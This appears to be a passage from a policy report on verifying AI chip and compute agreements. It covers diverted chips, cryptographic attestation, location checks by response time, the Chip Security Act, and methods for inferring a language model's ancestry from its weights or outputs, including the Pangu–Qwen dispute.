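A model's history also matters more when inspectors check its training. Shavit describes a party that reports one long training run as several short ones, each starting from the weights the last one produced, so that no single run reaches the limit. This has the same effect as leaving the base model out of a count of training compute. He would require every run to start from random weights that inspectors can reproduce from a short seed. But this would stop developers from building on published weights, as many now do. An agreement that permitted fine-tuning would need parties to name the earlier run or the public base model and add its operations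 to the total. Inspectors would then need records linking each model to its training.

Measuring a cluster's size or checking its work does not help inspectors with chips that they do not know about and that are spread among small sites.

### Chips diverted before the agreement

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total computing power. Those chips would already be in China when an agreement began, with paperwork that places them in other countries. Koopmanschap and Barten think the part of verification most likely to fail is finding existing hidden chips. If monitoring of new chips works, inspectors need to find the hidden ones only once, at the start of the agreement.

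How much the hidden chips could do depends on the agreement's limit on training runs. Under the European Commission's assumptions about speed and utilisation, one H100 does about 1.6 × 10²² operations in a year. Koopmanschap and Barten list several proposals that would ban training runs above certain sizes.

| Ban on runs above | H100s needed to reach it in a year | What the site would look like |
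|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations (the draft treaty) | 64 | Small enough for a shipping container |
| 10²⁵ (another proposal) | 640 | An ordinary building with air-cooled chillers |
| 10²⁷ (two more proposals) | 64,000 | About 80 megawatts, difficult to hide |

At the two lower limits, a tiny fraction of the diverted chips would be enough to break the agreement at sites that satellites cannot distinguish from other buildings. At 10²⁷, a violator would need about a tenth of the median estimate of diverted chips, either at one visible site or across many linked sites. Baker and colleagues note that decentralised training is improving, so a single visible site may not remain the only practical option. On present evidence, the argument from false provenance holds mainly against low limits.

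Most of the diverted chips are probably in ordinary Chinese data centres, since selling them in China is legal, and China could simply declare them. Whether it would do so depends partly on what the agreement requires owners to report. An owner who had to explain where each chip came from would expose the supplier to prosecution in the United States and might lose the next shipment. Owners would have less reason to hide their chips if they had to report only what the chips are and where they are. The United States would lose some evidence for its export cases, which seems worth accepting for a more complete list, though Congress might not agree.

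Hidden chips also matter less as they age. If chip efficiency improves 1.6-fold a year, new chips will do about ten times as much work per watt after five years. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce the computing needed for dangerous abilities, which would make hidden chips matter more.

### How far nuclear inspection is a guide

Nuclear inspectors count items too, but chips are easier to count in one respect, because they are separate items that can be identified individually. Much nuclear material is powder, liquid or gas, which inspectors have to measure with some error. However, a nuclear inspector can use a detector to tell a fuel assembly from a steel replica, whereas a chip that is switched off emits nothing, so an inspector has to open the server or turn it on to check the chip.

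Inspectors can use seals and cameras to monitor a site between visits. The IAEA has cameras in tamper-indicating housings, and Avellar and Grunewald describe a system that adds laser scanners to create a virtual boundary around stored items. Inspectors could seal stored chips in much the same way, but running chips need maintenance. At a replacement rate of 0.45 per cent a year, a site with 2,000 eight-GPU servers would replace about 72 GPUs annually. If each server had its own seal, legitimate repairs would require breaking a seal more than once a week, and each repair would be a chance to swap a chip. For running chips, cameras inside the server room would be more useful than seals.

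The analogy to nuclear inspections is weakest for undeclared sites. Inspectors who take swabs at a nuclear plant can find particles of material that its operator has already removed, but a server leaves no such trace. Unlike nuclear fuel, chips can also be used from another country over a network, and an operator can change what they are doing in seconds. Verifiers do have an advantage in production, because advanced chips come from a few factories and nobody could build another in secret today. A party that hid its existing chips would therefore have trouble adding to them.

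The IAEA has also had decades of experience and substantial help. According to Baker and colleagues, it has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than from its own inspections. An AI agreement between two rivals would rely even more on those agencies, whose evidence is hard for others to check.

### The cost of a false accusation

A mistaken finding can end an agreement that both sides were keeping. If the United States wrongly concluded that China was hiding smuggled chips, it might suspend its own obligations, and China might then expel the inspectors.

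Inspections would fairly often find servers at honest sites that could be mistaken for dummies. Suppose that 2 per cent of an honest site's servers are out of order on any given day. An inspector who switched on 59 of them would find at least one dead server about 70 per cent of the time. The inspector should open each dead server and look for the chips before treating it as a dummy. Suppose that this reduces the chance of wrongly flagging an honest site to 2 per cent, and that five of 500 large data centres are cheating. One round of inspections that caught 95 per cent of cheating sites would flag about ten honest sites and five dishonest ones, so about two thirds of the accusations would be wrong.

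Findings about origin are especially easy to get wrong because they concern past transactions between third parties. The gap in the Malaysian trade records that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling could partly reflect how the two countries record shipments through Hong Kong. Forgery can also implicate innocent owners. If two data centres each present a server with the same serial number, the registry shows that one is false but not which one, so both owners look equally guilty.

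A false declaration does not prove that the government lied. A government that relied in good faith on Company-1's paperwork would have declared thousands of servers that were no longer there. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and governments to report violations on their own territory, so that a government that reports promptly looks less complicit than one that says nothing. An honest government could then correct its declaration without admitting to cheating.

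For ambiguous evidence, they propose starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a closer investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the suspect cluster, and partial penalties. They also cite arms-control experience to support a standing commission of experts from both sides. For a suspected dummy, the middle steps could take an afternoon, because the inspector can ask to open the server. A suspicion that a warehouse in a third country shipped chips two years earlier could take months to resolve, and the commission might never get the records. An agreement should therefore reserve serious penalties for violations inspectors can establish now, such as missing or undeclared chips, and treat disputed histories as a reason to investigate further.

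## Proving what a chip is and where it is

An inspector must be able to recognise a chip before reporting it missing. In the Supermicro-linked case, serial-number stickers allegedly came off with a hair dryer, so they were not a reliable way to identify the hardware. Manufacturers can give a chip identifiers that are much harder to copy, the strongest of which is a secret key built into the chip. Most export rules depend on a chip's location, which the key doesn't reveal. To check location, verifiers can measure how quickly the chip replies to a message.

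### From labels to keys

A printed label is easy to copy or move. A serial number stored in the chip's electronics is somewhat better, since an empty box doesn't have one. An administrator can read the number by typing a command on the host server, but it reaches the inspector through software the owner controls. A cheap computer hidden in a dummy server could display whatever number the inspector expects.

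Physical features are harder to fake. No two chips are identical, because transistors vary slightly in speed and every package has its own microscopic surface texture. A manufacturer can record these differences, and an inspector can later compare the chip with the record. Even the manufacturer cannot deliberately reproduce them. However, someone must make the record before the chip leaves trusted hands, and it is probably too late to do this for most chips already in use. Comparing surface texture also requires opening the server and removing the cooling equipment.

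A secret key lets the inspector do the check electronically. The key is a long number stored inside the chip, whose circuits are designed to calculate with it but never output it. Each secret key has a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check what the chip signs with the secret key, but the public key doesn't help them produce a signature.

### Attestation step by step

1. The verifier chooses a fresh random number and sends it to the chip.
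2. The chip measures its own firmware, the low-level software that controls it. The measurement is a short code that changes if anyone alters the firmware.
3. The chip signs the random number and the measurement together with its secret key, and returns them with a certificate.
4. The verifier checks the certificate, a signed statement that this public key belongs to this chip. The signature on it may come from an intermediate authority with a certificate of its own, and the verifier follows this chain until it ends at the manufacturer's master key.
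5. The verifier uses the chip's public key to check the signature on the reply, confirms that it contains the random number just sent, and compares the measurement with the value for approved firmware.

The random number stops anyone from recording a genuine reply and playing it back later.

Nvidia already offers a version of this to data centres. According to Nvidia, software on the host server collects the GPU's signed measurements and sends them to Nvidia's attestation service. The service compares them with reference values that Nvidia creates when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The checks run daily or on demand. An inspector who sees only the result is trusting Nvidia both to certify the chip and to make the comparison. An inspection agency would do better to collect the signed measurements and check them itself.

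### A dummy server with a genuine label

Suppose a warehouse holds a dummy server with a sticker copied from a real one. The serial number on the sticker matches the sales records, so the dummy passes a visual inspection. The inspector then connects a laptop, sends the server a random number and waits for a signed reply.

An empty box sends no reply. A cheap computer that reports the right serial number has no key certified by Nvidia, so its signature fails at the fourth step. A recording of the real server's earlier reply fails at the fifth, because it contains an old random number. The owner could instead put in an old, inexpensive Nvidia GPU with its own key. Its signature would be genuine, but its certificate would belong to a different chip from the one in the records. An inspector could detect this mismatch only if someone had kept a list linking each serial number to a certificate.

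The owner's remaining option is to use a dummy with a network connection, which could forward the random number to the real server in another country and return that server's correct signed answer. An inspector on site can prevent this by first unplugging the machine being inspected from the network, but an inspector who sends the question over the internet cannot.

### What the signature leaves open

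A valid signature shows that a certain chip, running certain firmware, answered a question a moment ago. It doesn't show where the chip is.

A GPU's signature doesn't show who owns or uses the chip. The GPU signs the same way for the company that bought it, a thief, or a customer renting it from abroad. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a similar objection to location tracking, since knowing where a GPU is doesn't reveal who controls it.

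The basic check doesn't show what the chip is being used for, because it measures firmware, and the same firmware can run a weather simulation or train a language model. Some newer chips can also measure the program they are running. The verifier then needs to know which programs are permitted, and the owner has to be willing to run only those programs, in a form the verifier can recognise.

### Location from response time

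Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. Suppose a trusted computer in Singapore, called a landmark server, sends a chip a random number and gets the signed reply 10 milliseconds later. Light in fibre could have travelled about 2,000 kilometres in that time, and the message had to go out and come back, so the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away.

distance ≤ speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

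*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that locating a chip by its response time is much less precise than GPS but precise enough to enforce export rules, and harder to falsify. A radius of 1,000 kilometres around Singapore, for example, includes Malaysia and much of Indonesia but none of mainland China. GPS coordinates reach the verifier through equipment that the chip's owner controls, so the owner could alter them, whereas a quick reply has to come from nearby.

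The method also detects a dummy that forwards questions to a real chip elsewhere. If the dummy is in Kuala Lumpur and the real chip is in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, the answer takes at least 25 milliseconds to come back. A local chip should answer a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within a few milliseconds.

A chip's owner can delay its reply to a location check but cannot speed it up. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, a delay only widens the area in which the chip might be, and is itself a warning sign. Delaying replies from a chip that really is in Malaysia would make it look as if the chip might be in China, which does not help a smuggler.

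Cables do not run in straight lines and routers add delays, so a chip 300 kilometres away may look as though it could be 1,000 away. Each millisecond the chip takes to sign its reply adds another 100 kilometres to the circle's radius. The limit of 200,000 kilometres a second also applies only to fibre. Radio signals travel through air about one and a half times as fast, so a verifier who wants a limit that holds for any signal should use 1,500 kilometres for a 10-millisecond reply. That still excludes mainland China for a landmark in Singapore, but these allowances matter more near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from Chinese territory, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds, or 1 if it allowed for radio, to rule out China. A chip that took 2 milliseconds to sign could never pass this test. Adding landmarks in other directions helps because the chip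 must lie where all the circles overlap, but a long delay inside the chip enlarges every circle.

### Chips that do not answer

Location checks will rarely find a chip in China, because once a smuggler has moved it to Shenzhen, nobody there has a reason to connect it to a landmark server in Singapore. The checks can, however, show when a chip that should be responding from Malaysia has stopped.

Chips also go silent for innocent reasons, such as breaking down or sitting in storage. Suppose a system covers a million chips, and on an average day 30,000 are silent for innocent reasons and another 20,000 because they were smuggled. Most of the silent chips would not be smuggled. But if nine tenths of the 30,000 were back within a month, about 23,000 chips would have been silent for longer than that, 20,000 of them smuggled. Diverted servers also tend to disappear in large batches from the same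 buyer. If the servers that Company-1 ordered had been answering landmarks in early 2025, those that prosecutors say left for China in April and May would have fallen silent together, months before Supermicro's auditors looked at the replicas in August.

Checking a chip's location by response time requires its server to have been switched on at least once. Avellar and Grunewald note that response times reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. The first order in Operation Gatekeeper was for loose baseboards, which cannot reply until someone installs them in a server. A rule would therefore need a deadline for the first reply, perhaps 60 days after delivery, and someone to investigate buyers who miss it.

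Some data centres, particularly military ones, deliberately have no internet connection. An owner could install a landmark inside the building, but the verifier would have to trust that nobody moved it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports tracking, suggests on-site audits for these sites.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), judges each way of checking a chip's location on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It recommends a central system that checks location by response time, with physical inspectors to follow up leads. According to the report, the system would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost", and its main benefits would be leads for investigators and higher costs for smugglers. The report also says that the shortcomings of checking location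 by response time have had too little attention.

CSET proposes making one organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. This is sensible because, if every owner reported only on its own chips, the chips most likely to vanish would belong to the owner with the most reason to lie.

### Nvidia's location software

In December 2025, unnamed sources described a tool that Nvidia had demonstrated privately but not released. According to *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*, it was an optional software update that estimated a chip's location from the time the chip took to communicate with Nvidia's servers. An Nvidia official said it was about as precise as other internet-based services. Location Business News' *Nvidia Introduces Opt-In Software to Track and Manage AI GPU Fleets* reported that the tool used network and configuration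 data instead of GPS.

Unlike a network address, response time sets a physical limit on how far away a chip can be. An owner can use ordinary commercial software to make a network address in Shenzhen look like one in Kuala Lumpur.

The product, called Fleet Intelligence, is now free for owners of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. It is mainly a maintenance tool that monitors power, temperature and faults. The program that customers install on their servers is open source and cannot change the servers' settings. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer firms that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use the tool, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia also said it would continue its own checks at customers' sites.

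Fleet Intelligence covered a little over 100,000 GPUs at that point, about half of one per cent of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips of all makes that Koopmanschap and Barten counted. The new requirement will raise that share, but it leaves out large groups of buyers, such as universities and companies that use the GPUs themselves. A front company could claim to be one of these.

Fleet Intelligence also lacks attestation for older chips. It supports Nvidia's three latest generations, but offers attestation only on Vera Rubin and Blackwell, not Hopper. The H100 and H200, the chips in the headline charges of Operation Gatekeeper, are Hopper chips. The tool doesn't support the older A100s found in the same case at all. The Hopper limit seems to come from the product and not the chips themselves, since Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes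 a demonstration of signed location replies on H100s. If Nvidia extended attestation to Hopper, it would cover many of the chips that smugglers have been accused of moving.

Nvidia can give customers a strong incentive to take part by refusing to sell to those who won't. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Southeast Asian cloud providers must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told CRN that his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval for GPUs (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). He worried more about new rules "vilifying an entire region" and slowing sales to customers who had already passed screening.

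Nvidia still sells the chips and runs the servers that check them, and a bad result would embarrass it. For this reason, CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark and reporting servers.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would legally require such checks for exported AI chips. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after Supermicro's co-founder was indicted. By July, senators planned to add it to the annual defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026).

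On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the defense bill, which runs to more than 4,000 pages, and a House vote was possible the same week. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes the momentum behind the new controls to bipartisan criticism of Nvidia's chief executive. Both chambers still had to pass the bill, and the president had to sign it.

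Most people call this a bill about tracking chips by their signals, but the committee's version did not insist on that. It required a "chip security mechanism" and left the Commerce Department to choose. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from July 2025, lists the main options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic certifications by a US-headquartered company that keeps continuous, secure control of the chips;
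- location checks by response time through a trusted landmark server;
- other mechanisms that the secretary approves.

These options differ greatly in strength. Supermicro audited a warehouse in August 2025 and allegedly saw rows of replicas, so an exporter could satisfy the audit option with the same procedure that failed there. A certificate from a company that does control its chips is worth more, but it is still a statement by an interested party.

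Rehman (2026), a self-described amateur, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls the audits "periodic", which doesn't require them to be random or unannounced. She also objects that the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The scope of that clause may matter more. It covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so chips that had already reached their destination would presumably escape the requirement unless they changed hands again.

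CSET would let companies choose their own method during a testing period, after which BIS could mandate the best one. That is reasonable if the testing period ends. Otherwise, a company that wants to avoid finding diversion will keep choosing the weakest method.

### Can it be done, and is it a back door?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia representatives had told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account. Less than three weeks later it made Fleet Intelligence compulsory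 for some customers as a way of verifying location, which makes Foster's account easy to believe. It is still fair to call tracking untested at the scale of millions of chips.

Nvidia's published objection, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), argues that GPUs should not contain mechanisms that let someone disable them remotely without the user's knowledge and consent. A back door is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch is a way to turn it off from outside. If a chip has either, criminals and hostile governments can look for it too.

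CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China demanded documents about an alleged back door in the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had one. In July 2026, Beijing also condemned the chip measures in the US defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

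Supporters reply that the bill requires neither a kill switch nor geofencing, which would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that location data would stay with companies, which would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It contrasts this with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device designed to let the US government read messages.

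Supporters are right that signing a random number gives the verifier none of the customer's data and no power to stop the chip. Nvidia's tool works roughly this way, and customers can read the code that runs on their servers. But they cannot read all of the firmware, and a foreign customer cannot confirm that the chip can do nothing more. That customer also has to accept that an American company will tell an American agency when the customer's chips look suspicious. This is less intrusive than a kill switch, but the difference is unlikely to reassure Beijing, and a mandate would make the next accusation of a hidden function harder to dismiss.

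### Who vouches for the manufacturer

Attestation ultimately relies on the manufacturer's master key, so a verifier can trust the result only as far as they trust the manufacturer. That works for American export controls, where BIS checks Nvidia's chips and can prosecute the company, but much less well between rival states.

Suppose the United States and China agreed to cap their AI chips and each used attestation to check the other. Huawei would hold the master key for Ascend processors. If Chinese officials told Huawei to certify keys for a thousand cheap circuit boards, the boards would produce valid signatures and pass as Ascends. Huawei could also certify two chips under one identity to hide one from the count. China would have the same worry about Nvidia, which answers to the US government. Either side might therefore refuse the other's certificates even if neither company had done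 anything dishonest.

The two governments could reduce the problem by having inspectors from both sides watch the factory install the keys. They could also open a random sample of attested machines, since an inspector could tell a fake board from an Ascend by examining it. Both measures would again require physical access.

Researchers with physical access have also broken some attestation systems, so a passed check is weaker evidence when a government might be cheating than when a smuggler is only relabeling chips. An owner who obtained a chip's secret key could use it to answer from Malaysia while the chip was in Shenzhen, and the response time would then indicate the wrong location. Manufacturers can fix some weaknesses with new firmware, but others last until the owner replaces the chip.

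### Seals, visits and new hardware

Physical methods are most useful where electronic ones fail, for chips that are boxed, offline or too old to produce cryptographic signatures. A tamper-evident seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the inspector closed it. A good seal has a random pattern, such as glitter set in varnish, which the inspector photographs and later compares. Seals work only if the inspector looks inside before sealing the container and returns to check the pattern. Ordinary anti-tampering tape provides neither check, and at the Gatekeeper warehouse someone had put more tape over it.

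Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how companies protected chips by having employees watch a production run, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate, which is expensive and open to abuse. American authorities have used a cheaper method. According to Reuters, as quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), they secretly placed tracking devices in shipments that they thought likely to be diverted. A hidden tracker covers the part of the journey that location checks based on response times miss, but it shows the location of the box, which may no longer contain the chip.

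Inspector visits remain the best way to resolve a doubt, but they are slow and costly. Avellar and Grunewald recommend them for high-risk exports instead of routine use, and note that the $450 million requested for BIS in the 2027 financial year would not fully close its resource gap. Video inspections cost less, but an owner can stage them or use AI to fake the footage. Sellers already do some of this work. In July 2026 Nvidia reportedly cut its list of authorised Asian customers after sending inspectors and telephoning buyers to check whether their businesses were genuine (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*).

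| Method | What it establishes | Where it fails | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label or software serial number | What the owner wants it to | Any deliberate fraud | Almost free, in use |
| Attestation | This chip, with this firmware, answered | Old chips, untrusted manufacturers | In use on newer Nvidia chips |
| Response time | The chip is within a certain distance | Chips in storage, offline or near a border | Working software, no large-scale mandate yet |
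| Seal | Nobody has opened this box | Chips that need frequent repair | Cheap, but someone must return to check |
| Physical inspection | What is in the room on that day | Large numbers of sites | Available now, expensive per visit |
| Purpose-built governance hardware | Potentially also what the chip is doing | All existing chips, if built into new ones | Mostly proposals |

The last row covers designs that go beyond proving a chip's identity and location. According to *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a 2025 paper from rebuilding.tech, the United States went from restricting a few countries in 2022 to restricting all but 18 in 2025, partly because smuggling was so easy, and such broad limits push buyers towards other suppliers. The paper's alternative is to sell more widely, on condition that the chips carry features that let the seller or a regulator check what happens to them.

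The more ambitious designs put a second, secure processor next to the AI chip, inside an enclosure that detects tampering. The second processor would monitor the AI chip's work and could enforce rules, such as a limit on how many chips can join one cluster. This is much closer to what Nvidia and Beijing object to, because a device that enforces a rule can also stop the chip. Both sides might still accept it in an agreement if they designed and inspected it together, as they could with the separate devices that Baker and colleagues prefer.

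Time is probably a bigger obstacle than cost. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only location system would cost under $1 million to run for several years. Hardware would cost more, but if a separate device cost $1,000 and served one server with eight GPUs, it would add about half of one per cent to the price of the GPUs, at the roughly $23,000 a chip that Hsu paid. Engineers have to settle a chip's security features well before production begins, and rival governments would have to agree on the design and satisfy themselves that it contained nothing else. Factories would keep making chips without these features in the meantime.

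## Inferring a model's ancestry from the model itself

A manufacturer can build a secret key into a chip, but a model is a file of numbers. Anyone who has the file can copy it, rename it and change any of the numbers. Further training usually preserves much of the original model, though, and an outsider can sometimes use what remains to identify the model a developer started from.

Inferring a model's ancestry from the model itself is necessary because the public record is incomplete. Hugging Face lets developers name a model's base but doesn't check the entry, and more than 60 per cent of the site's models document no parent, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026).

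| What may survive | Who can examine it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration file, tokeniser, copyright notices | Anyone with the files | Easy to delete, and easy to copy without the weights |
| Patterns in the weights | Anyone with the weights | Some patterns also appear in unrelated models, and distillation leaves none |
| Similar answers | Anyone with API access | Shared training data and distillation also produce them |

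The first clues about the origins of Rakuten's and Upstage's models came from accompanying files, but a careful developer would have removed those clues. Evidence of a model's ancestry is harder to remove from its weights and answers.

### Comparing weights

Before pretraining, a developer sets a new model's weights to random numbers. Pretraining changes those weights a great deal, but fine-tuning then changes them only slightly, so a fine-tuned model's weights stay close to its parent's, position by position. There is no reason to expect such a match between two models that started from different random numbers, even if they were trained on the same text.

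Cosine similarity measures this match. It is close to 1 when two long lists of numbers rise and fall together, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir got 0.998 when they compared a compressed copy of Mistral-7B with the original, and 0.003 when they compared the copy with an unrelated model of the same shape.

The tool samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model and compares the sample with 37 well-known base models. In a test on models whose makers had documented the parent, it identified the right parent for all 13 models scored and made no false match in 107 wrong pairings. This is a good result, but the test was small. Zero errors in 107 pairings is still compatible with a true error rate of nearly 3 per cent, and because the pairings reuse the same models, they amount to fewer than 107 separate trials. The tool returned "no match" for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developer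 had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers, so a "no match" doesn't establish that a model is original.

To hide a model's origin, a developer can reorder its neurons or rotate its matrices. If they do this consistently, the model gives the same answers, but its weights no longer match the original's position by position. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) presents a method for undoing much of this. It works because a model's random starting weights also give it an arbitrary orientation, which has no effect on its answers. Training changes what affects the answers, so it mostly leaves the orientation alone, and the model's descendants inherit it.

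Zhang and Goldstein take each model's embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every token, and calculate the rotation that best lines up one table with the other. For a parent and its unmodified descendant, the best rotation is almost no rotation. If someone has shuffled the neurons, it simply reorders them. For unrelated models, it looks random. The method then estimates the probability that chance would have produced such a good fit. It still works if the tokeniser changes, because it can use the tokens that both models share. Zhang and Goldstein report strong results even after trillions of tokens of further training, though they concede that some combinations of disguises could escape detection.

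Other researchers also look for traces of a model's random initialization. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) tested models fine-tuned from Llama-2-7b on between 5 million and 500 billion tokens. It also compared models descended from the same base with models that had a different base but the same later training data. Several older methods mostly detected similar training data rather than shared ancestry, which is a serious fault in evidence meant to show copying.

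### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen

The best-known public attempt to infer a model's ancestry from weight patterns went badly for nearly everyone involved. Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. On 4 July, a little-known group called HonestAGI posted an analysis on GitHub claiming that Huawei had built it by upcycling Alibaba's much smaller Qwen2.5-14B, which means copying the small model's weights into a larger mixture-of-experts model and continuing training.

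In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) compared Pangu with Qwen using the models' attention matrices. Each layer of a language model has four of these, called query, key, value and output. For each matrix, the researchers calculated the standard deviation, which measures how widely its numbers spread. Plotting these values from the first layer to the last gives four curves per model. The researchers rescaled the curves so that only the shape mattered, then calculated the correlation between Pangu's curves and Qwen's.

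The four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7. As a check, Yoon and colleagues looked at a model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from Qwen-1.8B, and its curves resembled its parent's.

TMTPost's *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (2025) reports that some commenters rejected the method because a standard deviation is too crude to show that two models are related. They had a point, since randomly shuffling the numbers in a matrix would destroy the model but leave the standard deviation unchanged. The curves are also short and fairly smooth, so two models whose values happen to rise towards the last layer will correlate strongly whatever their origins.

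The background range was also weak, because nine of the fourteen models that Yoon and colleagues list were Alibaba's own, which left few unrelated families to compare. Within the Qwen family, correlations ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. Pangu's correlation of 0.927 is high, but much closer to the top of that range than to 0.7.

Later tests of the same statistic gave mixed results. On a benchmark that Zhang and Goldstein used, it classified 99.6 per cent of cases correctly. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, tested it on pairs drawn from more than 110 models. They agree that it gives high scores to models that share a base, but found that it could not cleanly separate independently trained models from models of different sizes in the same series. Both results can be true if the statistic rarely misses a descendant but sometimes gives a high score to a pair with no shared weights,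 which is the possibility that mattered for Huawei.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July. It said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), and pointed to innovations in its architecture. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), the model's technical report, describes one of them, which is to choose experts in groups so that work is spread more evenly across the chips. But upcycling always changes the architecture, so a new architecture doesn't rule it out. The use of Huawei's own Ascend chips doesn't rule it out either, because they could have been used to continue training Qwen or to train a new model from scratch.

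The accusers also pointed to a notice in Huawei's code reading "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". The notice shows that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but it is poor evidence about where the model's weights came from. Huawei more or less accepted that it had reused the code when it said that it followed open-source licences and marked copyright clearly.

The analysis disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* found it still available in a web archive. On 7 July TMTPost reported that Alibaba had not commented. Bin Adil and Aamir complain that people argued for days about the 0.927 score before anyone compared it with the scores of unrelated pairs. The score justified only a closer look. Both companies had published their weights, so anyone could investigate further with a more precise method, without Huawei's help.

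### Agreement on the next word

Most commercial models are available only through an API, so outsiders can examine only their answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test for this situation.

1. The tester collects a few thousand unfinished sentences that could continue in many ways, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". A sentence like "To be or not to" would be useless, since almost every model continues it with "be".
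2. The tester sends each one to the suspect model, to the candidate parent, and to several control models that are clearly not the suspect's ancestors. Only the first token of each reply counts.
3. The tester calculates how often the suspect agrees with the candidate, and how often it agrees with each control.
4. For each control, a statistical test checks whether the suspect's agreement with the candidate is higher by more than chance would explain.
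5. The tester names the candidate as the parent only if it beats every control.

Even separate base models sometimes give the same token, so testers need controls to know how much agreement is normal. In one group of small models that Nikolić and colleagues examined, pairs of separate base models gave the same token 33 per cent of the time on average. Without such controls, a tester who saw 50 per cent agreement could not tell whether that was high.

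The comparison in the fourth step is a z-test. If μ is the agreement with the candidate, μ′ the agreement with the control, p the average of the two and T the number of prompts, then

z = (μ − μ′) ÷ √(2p(1 − p) ÷ T)

Suppose the suspect agrees with the candidate on 60 per cent of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 52 per cent. Then z is about 6.2, far beyond what chance produces. If the figures were 54 and 52 per cent, z would be about 1.6, and the candidate would fail. More controls mean more chances for a lucky result, so the thresholds also become stricter as controls are added. With ten controls, the strongest comparison must have less than a 0.5 per cent probability of arising by chance, and the weakest less than 5 per cent.

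Nikolić and colleagues ran the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. They didn't specify a suspected parent, so the test could name any base model in the collection as the parent, or none. With 3,000 prompts, about 90 to 95 per cent of the parents it named were correct (precision), and it found about 80 to 90 per cent of the real derivations (recall).

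In the collection of smaller models, going from 1,000 to 2,000 prompts raised recall from 68 to 77 per cent but cut precision from 94 to 92 per cent. The two-point gap in the example shows why precision can fall. At 30,000 prompts its z would be about 4.9, and the candidate would pass. The extra prompts would show that the gap is real, but not whether it exists only because the two models had more training text in common.

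Poor controls reduced precision far more. When Nikolić and colleagues picked only four controls at random, precision fell to 55 per cent for the larger models and below 10 per cent for the smaller and more varied ones. A coding model will look related to any other coding model if the controls are all general chatbots. The researchers also assumed that nobody was trying to beat the test, but a developer who knew about it could alter the model's first words.

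### A list of possible parents

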